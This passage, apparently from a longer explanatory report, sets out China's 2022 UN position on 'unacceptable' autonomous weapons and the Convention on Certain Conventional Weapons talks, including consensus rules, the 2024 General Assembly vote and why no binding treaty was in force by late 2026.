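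China's 2022 paper for the UN talks separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human control at any stage, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. The paper is usually read as requiring all five features, which would make a drone with a working off switch or a frozen model acceptable. The paper does identify learning in use as a danger, which Directive 3000.09 does not do directly. But it states a diplomatic position and doesn't show how China's armed forces test or review their weapons.

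### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The current group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text that nearly all others support.

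Many states favour a two-part agreement that would prohibit autonomous weapons that people can't adequately control or that can't comply with the law of war, and restrict the targets, area and duration of use for the rest. The United States has long preferred voluntary measures and argued that existing law already applies. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations in New York, where no state has a veto. However, General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join.

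Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force by early December. A new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so even one adopted at the November conference could not have taken effect that year. Armed forces that use autonomous weapons remain bound by the general law of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.
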